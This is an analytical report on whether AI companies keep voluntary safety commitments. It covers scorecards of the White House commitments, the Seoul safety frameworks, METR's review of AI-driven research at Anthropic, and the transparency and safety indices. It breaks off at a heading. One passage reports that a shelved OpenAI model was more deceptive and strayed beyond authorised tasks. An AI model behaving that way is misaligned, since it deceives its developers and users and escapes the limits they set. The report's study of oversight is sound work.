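Wang and colleagues give the higher figure in their results, but they also say there that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which is true only if Palantir scored zero. The lower figure is better to quote because Palantir's three points are not evidence of any security. Excluding Palantir from the calculation altogether gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8 percent.

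These inconsistencies seem to come from late changes that the researchers did not carry through to every table and abstract. They don't affect the order of the top companies, and readers can find them only because the researchers published all their scores and reasons.

### Would other people have given the same scores?

Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 percent. But two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. Researchers commonly correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

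(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The calculation needs to know how often each scorer gave a point. Suppose both gave one to 53.3 percent of pairs, the same share as in the final scores. They would then both say yes by chance 28.4 percent of the time and both say no 21.8 percent of the time, so chance agreement would be 50.2 percent:

(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

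The result depends little on the assumption. If one scorer gave points to 45 percent of pairs and the other to 60 percent, it is 0.52. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues call their raw agreement "substantial", but under the same rule that term applies only to values above 0.60.

The scorers initially disagreed on 117 pairs, about seven per company. Discussion among four people probably improved the final scores, but another team might well have settled many of those pairs differently. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore means very little, but the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for such disagreements to explain.

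Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the White House's vague wording. This seems right, because two careful people can easily differ on whether a company has "advanced privacy".

### What a zero means

A company can score zero because it kept a promise in private, or because what it published did not meet the criteria. According to the researchers' notes, they found no relevant evidence for 14 of Apple's 26 zeros, and evidence that fell short for the other 12. For example, Apple described attacking its own models to find flaws but did not say which kinds of risk it had tested for.

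Some of the criteria were strict. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got a zero because the fund's description covered what AI can do and not its limitations or its effects on society.

The criterion for external red-teaming had odd results. IBM hired an outside company to attack its Granite models but got no point, because it gave too little detail about how the work was done. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI all got the point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. IBM's arrangement may well have been more thorough, but readers had no way to know.

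A score of zero is also weaker evidence of inaction if the company had a reason to keep quiet. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. For the other 23, Wang and colleagues scored companies on disclosures they had never promised to make. They argue that this is fair because the companies made the commitments in public and say they support transparency. That argument justifies criticising companies for secrecy, but not concluding that a company did nothing.

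The zeros for model weight security are the weakest evidence of a broken promise, because describing a company's defences in detail could help thieves. Still, at least one company documented each of the three security measures, so others could probably say more without much risk. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret because the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and Meta let anyone download the weights of the model it was scored on. The commitment could still have applied before Meta released the weights.

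A zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more informative, because a reward works only if people know about it. Even so, Cohere scored zero despite mentioning an invitation-only programme, because it gave too little information about it. Anthropic and Inflection got the point for programmes that were also closed to the general public.

The evidence is clearest for public reporting, because the promise itself was to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed forbidden uses. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks such as help with weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Companies were more willing to publish information that would help sell a product or protect them from blame than information that might show the product was dangerous.

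That still doesn't prove that the other eleven companies broke their word on safety evaluations. The White House limited the commitment to models above a certain level of capability, and let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, which seems sensible, but some of those models may not have been powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

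A three-way score would have avoided some of this confusion. When Australian campaigners graded their government in 2013, they kept "no action" separate from "insufficient information". An AI monitor could do the same and add a grade for cases where outside evidence contradicts the company's claims.

### Why a high score doesn't show that the promise worked

The researchers measured each company only once, so they have no baseline from before it signed. Their sources suggest that some of the conduct they credited began before the companies signed. Salesforce got the point for protecting children because of its role in an industry task force, but the cited source is a Thorn document from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. Scale AI got a point for listing inappropriate uses in a policy from 2022.

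Some companies may have done what the White House wanted for commercial reasons, not because it asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that market forces explain why every company reported its models' capabilities. They also suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited their business. If so, some of what these seven companies promised was what they were already doing.

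Researchers could estimate the effect of signing by applying the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by June 2023, and to similar companies that never signed. If signatories improved more than the others, that would be some evidence that the commitments worked, though not conclusive, because companies that expect to improve may be more willing to sign.

### What a journalist found by asking

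In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked each of them what it had done about each commitment. All except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research. She found less evidence of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

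Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with hers. Their findings on watermarking do, but their other scores for the same seven companies partly contradict her findings. These companies averaged 57 percent on red-teaming, below their averages for information sharing (75), rewards for reporting flaws (71) and public reporting (76).

Some of this comes from the scoring rules. The seven companies got many of their information-sharing points for joining organisations, and lost red-teaming points for failing to cover every risk on a list. The two reviews also had different purposes. Heikkilä was looking for what had changed in a year, and a company can have good public reports without having improved them. Wang and colleagues' study is the better guide to what companies disclosed, because they had hundreds of documents while Heikkilä had brief replies from the companies. But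 their study confirms her findings less well than it seems to, and both reviews lacked the internal records needed to check what companies said.

### What the researchers would change

Wang and colleagues first recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. This would have prevented many of the disputes between their scorers, but a specific goal can be easy to measure without serving the commitment's purpose. This happened with the UN's indicators on women and war, when officials replaced a measure of whether courts protected witnesses with hours of training. Similarly, a company could replace "protect children", which is too vague to score, with a promise to sign one partnership agreement a year, which would be easy to score but might not protect any children.

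They also want promises that fit each company's business. It made little sense to ask companies that barely develop models to guard model weights, and the automatic points were an attempt to correct for this afterwards. The White House did better in September 2024 with commitments against sexual abuse through AI-generated images. Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

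The most important recommendation is regular public reporting in a standard form, because companies currently decide for themselves whether they have kept their promises. For example, Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, although the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who report flaws but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

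Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments, with what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as a model for other companies. The format would be easy to copy and would save monitors a great deal of searching. Wang and colleagues add that having such a page doesn't mean Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's. Anthropic writes the page itself, just as the British government writes its own reports to Parliament, so a monitor would need other evidence to learn what the page omits.

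## Do AI companies publish and follow their own safety frameworks?

The promises AI companies made at Seoul are easier to check than most of the White House commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with their own risk thresholds by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* also lists the harder promise, to hold back any model whose risks stay above those thresholds.

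Anyone can check online whether a company has published a safety framework. Judging the framework's quality takes longer and involves more opinion. Checking whether the company follows it usually requires evidence that only the company has.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of the frameworks. The table shows how METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorted the 20 signatories in December 2025.

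| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something related (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

By this count, 60 percent of signatories have published a safety framework, which is the easiest part of the promise. Including IBM and Samsung would raise the figure to 70 percent, but METR has good reason to list them separately. IBM summarised how it already governs AI and did not say how it would manage severe risks, while Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

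Companies published nearly all of the twelve frameworks by the Paris summit or within weeks of it, several only days before it opened, though xAI's was still a draft. METR still counted twelve in June 2026. The deadline seems to have hurried companies that intended to publish anyway, but it had no effect on the others, including Paris-based Mistral, once it had passed.

The number of signatories changed too. The British government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Ten of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul have published a framework, as have two of the four that joined later.

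The Seoul Tracker, an independent report card, went online on the summit's opening day. It grades the text of each company's framework and, where there is evidence, how well the company has implemented it. Its creator found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped, but asked readers not to take the grades too seriously because they were one person's opinion.

### How good are the frameworks?

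*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) contains the most detailed grading. They based 65 criteria on how safety-critical industries manage risk and applied them to all twelve frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for this work.

The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Even the highest-scoring company could reach 52 percent by matching the best existing practice on every criterion. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, named the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

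The Seoul promise depends on the missing numerical limit on risk. Companies mostly set capability thresholds, such as a model being able to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A risk limit would instead state how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. To use invented figures, it might allow no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Without such a limit, a company whose model has crossed a capability threshold can add some safeguards and declare the remaining risk acceptable, and nobody outside the company can show that it is wrong.

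A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack. Other critics reached similar conclusions, though. An article by the Federation of American Scientists faults the frameworks for underspecified risk thresholds and insufficiently cautious safeguards. The AI Safety Index, a broader scorecard, also grades companies partly on their frameworks.

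Some companies also wrote exceptions into their frameworks. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised security measures only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could drop a measure that cost too much. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google has a good reason for this, since some safeguards do little for the world if only one developer has them. But when the companies each promised at Seoul to hold back their own models, they made no exception for what rivals did.

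### Rules that changed before they applied

The Seoul terms let a company change its approach if it explains why, and the leading companies have used this freedom. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would change the risks the world already faced. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would address persuasion through its rules for usage and model behavior.

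In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change at a more awkward time, eight days before it first applied a stricter level of security to a new model. The change meant that this level no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said it would improve its protection against them as it prepared for the next level up. That order may be sensible, but it also meant that Anthropic did not have to meet the original standard when the level took effect.

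Anthropic made a larger change to its commitment to pause. The first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. By 2026 Anthropic had separated its own plans from more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

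This may be correct as a prediction, but it is an argument against the Seoul promise itself, which each company made on its own behalf. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have now made some of their most important safeguards depend on what their rivals do, so if each waits for the others, none has to stop.

Frequent revision is also a practical problem for monitors. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect in ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, but it keeps the old versions online with marked-up comparisons, so anyone can see what changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists new thresholds for AI-driven research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. A monitor has to judge conduct by the version in force at the time, and separately ask why the company replaced it.

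### Failures that companies admitted

Much of the public evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model tests three days later than its own schedule required. The delay was trivial, but the disclosure showed that someone was checking whether the company kept to its schedule.

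A disclosure in the August 2026 report was more serious. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan and block conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the safeguard, until April 2026. For eleven months, a safeguard that Anthropic presented as part of its defences was missing from a very large number of conversations, and nobody could have learned this by reading its policy. This doesn't mean that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

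Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, was more reassured than alarmed by the report as a whole. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. Counting admitted failures would therefore be a poor way to rank companies, because it would put Anthropic below any company that had the same problems and kept quiet. Anthropic also has a policy that lets staff report non-compliance and protects them from retaliation, which makes such failures more likely to come to light.

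Companies also announce when they have kept a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find such flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The commitment is well made because it has a date and a standard of comparison, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

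### Models that companies held back

The most demanding promise in a framework is to hold back a model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

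OpenAI gave up a planned release of a major product, so its safety standards clearly had some influence on the decision. The decision is better evidence of that influence than anything a company publishes about its standards. It is weaker evidence that the Seoul promise works, because OpenAI referred to company standards, not a threshold in its published framework. Outsiders also can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results.

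Companies also use unreleased models in their own research. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The Seoul promise covers developing a dangerous model as well as deploying it, so a monitor who watches only product launches will miss part of what companies promised.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research

The best-documented test of a company against its own framework concerns the speed of AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, models could become dangerous faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic therefore set a threshold as an early warning. The company reaches it if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve.

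Zinner writes that Anthropic defines the doubling as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without that help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

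In the public version of its August report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company put into use.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two still seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

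At a factor of 1.97, a year's work yields 23.6 months of progress at the old pace, about eleven days short of the 24 months the threshold requires. "Less than a factor of 2" was technically accurate, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that the threshold was not close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also called it "plausible" that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

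### What METR found inside the company

METR reached these views during a much larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse particular requests, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

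The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. METR asked how much faster Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 than from March 2024 until then.

| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are scores on the index rising? | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent confidence interval); 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis |
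| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times | Two explanations, below |
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, on all the evidence? | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| How much of the current speed-up is due to AI? | About 80 percent | Substantial; a subjective judgement |

The figure of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later improvement look too large. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR did not settle the question. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

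AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's narrower conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can grade the result, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking, and the benchmarks provide much less evidence about that.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict a doubling, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, which had not sped up in the same way, so for progress to double overall, researchers would have to find better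 methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when people work faster. The equation is a simplification, but it shows why staff estimates of their own speed are not comparable with a threshold for the pace of progress.

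Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the estimate of "about two" has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which includes values on both sides of the threshold of two. METR also used a baseline period that ran up to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy specifies a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was temporarily slow before late 2025, as it may have been, METR's comparison would overstate the speed-up.

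### The evidence readers could not see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered. METR reports that it could share its broad conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

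Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

This reason deserves some weight. A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help its rivals, and if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report. He also endorsed a suggestion that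 Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

METR still got clearly more access than outsiders usually do. Anthropic let it read private figures and say publicly that the published figures looked more favorable than the private ones. By contrast, the British government completed a baseline study for its plan on women, peace and security but let no outside monitor read it.

### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

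While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies that do this must describe their risks to investors in a filing, and the wording changed twice in about two weeks, as Zinner documents:

- On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
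- On 2 November, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration in time.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and removed the sentence about current models.

METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the second and third versions, but the timing doesn't establish that METR forced the change. Three days earlier, Anthropic had already said it was close to the threshold. However, METR had been working inside the company since August and may have influenced its thinking long before publishing anything.

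Zinner reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on how its existing models had performed. The day before, Anthropic had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the decision, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

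There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because much of the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how large a speed-up it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

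It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic followed its policy. If it crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. If it did not cross the threshold until the autumn, it acted promptly and relied on the stricter part of its rule, which counts expected progress as well as observed progress. In either case, Anthropic chose an unusual place to disclose that it had met one of the most important thresholds in its safety policy. The disclosure was in a document written for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow the policy had to read the investor document to find out.

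The consequences were modest, because meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy calls for recording critical development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models are aligned, and risk reports with outside review. These measures are useful, and some could be expensive. But a company that can carry on past a threshold has little reason to hide that it got there, so Anthropic's eventual candour is weak evidence of what a company would do if the threshold required it to stop.

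### Proposals for regular outside reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied widely in how much METR could see and who controlled publication. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR thought this review came closer to rigorous outside scrutiny than earlier exercises, but warned that the practices used would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

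The next review, by METR (2026) in May 2026, was more critical. It examined the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a question it investigated that autumn. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and published reviews of both versions so that readers could see the difference.

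*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review in October, for which the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But a review that the company can suppress is weak protection, because readers see only the reviews it allows.

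METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents used inside all four companies at the same time. Apart from a few cases that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Joint assessments make it harder for a company to argue that scrutiny puts it alone at a disadvantage, though taking part was still voluntary.

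None of these exercises was quite a compliance review, which would check whether the company had done each thing its framework promised. METR mostly assessed whether Anthropic's argument about risk was sound. A compliance reviewer could, for example, have compared the records of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers with the records of all its conversations. That check would probably have found the gap in the contractors' conversations long before eleven months had passed.

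*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent body could assess whether a company is following its safety framework. Those designing a review have to decide who conducts it, what evidence the reviewers may see, how to judge compliance, how much to publish, when to conduct the review, and what the company must do with the findings. For each decision, the paper offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company could start small.

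According to the paper, reviews should improve compliance and give outsiders some assurance, but they also have drawbacks. Showing reviewers sensitive files creates another way for secrets to leak, the work takes staff time, and a bad result can damage a company's reputation. Other industries have partly solved these problems with confidentiality rules and vetted auditors. The risk to reputation is arguably also part of the purpose, since companies would have little reason to prepare for a review that could never embarrass them.

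Scheduled reviews would help because companies now largely decide when a review happens. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it. A fixed schedule would also stop a company from inviting reviewers only when it expected a good result.

Reviewers are also scarce. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its assessments, but it has written model frameworks and offers to help companies write theirs, so it could judge a framework it helped shape. It also needs the companies' goodwill to get access again, much as GAPS needs the British government's. A second reviewer with the same access would show how far other experts share METR's judgement. This is especially important because readers can't see most of the evidence and have to trust the reviewer.

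## Have public scores changed what AI companies do?

A public scorecard doesn't require access to a company's files, so its makers can grade companies that would never let in a reviewer like METR. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories only once, so their scores can't show whether the companies changed. But researchers at Stanford University have published three rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index.

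The Stanford researchers have good evidence that their index led companies to publish more, although several of the largest later published less. There is much less evidence that either scorecard made a company behave more safely.

### Three rounds of the Transparency Index

The Stanford team uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score how much a company discloses about its flagship model. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; the model's abilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as how the company enforces its rules for users. When the team launched the index in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, a project leader, hoped companies would be motivated to become more open by seeing how they compared with competitors, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

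The team has gathered its evidence differently in each round. In the first, it searched for what ten companies had already published, then let them dispute their scores. For 2024, it asked 19 developers to report on every indicator themselves, and 14 did (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). For 2025, it asked 23, and seven agreed. One company declined because it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another because its staff were too busy (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The team itself wrote reports for six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

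The table gives points out of 100 for five large companies that the team scored in every round.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of these five | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

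In one passage, Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Meta (28) and Anthropic (43) than in their table, but only the table's scores are consistent with the overall average. A sixth company, AI21 Labs, also took part in all three rounds, and its score rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

### How much of the rise and fall was real?

Companies disclosed more in 2024. The team kept the same 100 indicators, and the eight developers it had scored before gained 19 points on average, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the rise. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. They published this information in reports they wrote at the team's request, which makes the link between the index and the disclosure unusually direct. Some of the new information was minor,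 such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data.

Transparency scores fell less in 2025 than the headline figure suggests. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that "companies score worse this year", with a drop of 17 points. But the team had added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5 points, while the nine returning companies averaged 49.2. Eight of those nine (all but AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly) went from an average of 52.9 in 2024 to 47.1 in 2025, a drop of about six points, or roughly a third of the headline fall.

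Even those six points don't prove that companies became more secretive, because the team wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, adapted 36 from old ones and left only nine unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, for example by covering only the five largest sources of data.

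Scores also depend on who writes the report, because a company can include facts that an outsider would not find. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and scored 55. In 2025 the team wrote the report, on a model whose weights Mistral had kept private, and the score fell to 18.

Some companies did disclose less than before. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used, and it released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Wan and colleagues give these as examples but do not calculate an average for the nine unchanged indicators, so it is unclear how much disclosure actually declined.

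The five large companies in the table ended with almost the same scores they had started with. The criteria were generally stricter by 2025, so 38 points probably represented more disclosure than in 2023. Still, these companies lost much of what they had gained in 2024.

IBM is the best evidence of a stronger effect. Its score rose from 64 to 95, the index's highest ever, and almost all its answers followed the format of the sample answers the index team had supplied. The index also seems to have had some effect on model weight security, the White House commitment with the least public evidence. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence from 11 of 16 companies. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Stanford index disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two studies cover different companies and set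 different standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Stanford's AI institute, which houses the project, has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

### Letter grades for safety

In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute tries to grade how well companies manage risk, which is harder to score than disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, reviewed evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies.

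The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of very advanced AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Panel members graded each domain and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual grades confidential.

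The table shows overall grades from three of the Future of Life Institute's four editions, leaving out July 2025. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The other grades come from the institute's summary.

| Company | Late 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
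| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

The three leading companies improved after 2024 and then stopped improving. Small changes in grade mean little. A C+ requires at least 2.3 points and OpenAI got 2.28, so its fall from C+ to C could reflect a difference of a few hundredths of a point. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, because a D requires at least 1.0 and they got 0.65 and 0.47. Panel members may also expect more as models become more powerful, so a company may have to do more each year to keep the same grade.

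The institute does not credit its grades with any of the improvements. Meta rose from an F to a D+, but it published its first safety framework around the February 2025 Seoul deadline, which would have helped its grade. In 2026 the institute noted that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. This timing suggests that companies were responding to the law at least as much as to their grades.

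The institute's advice to individual companies could allow a better test. For instance, it asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives. These points are specific enough that if a company addressed one soon afterwards, the index would be a plausible cause.

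### A safety report that came late

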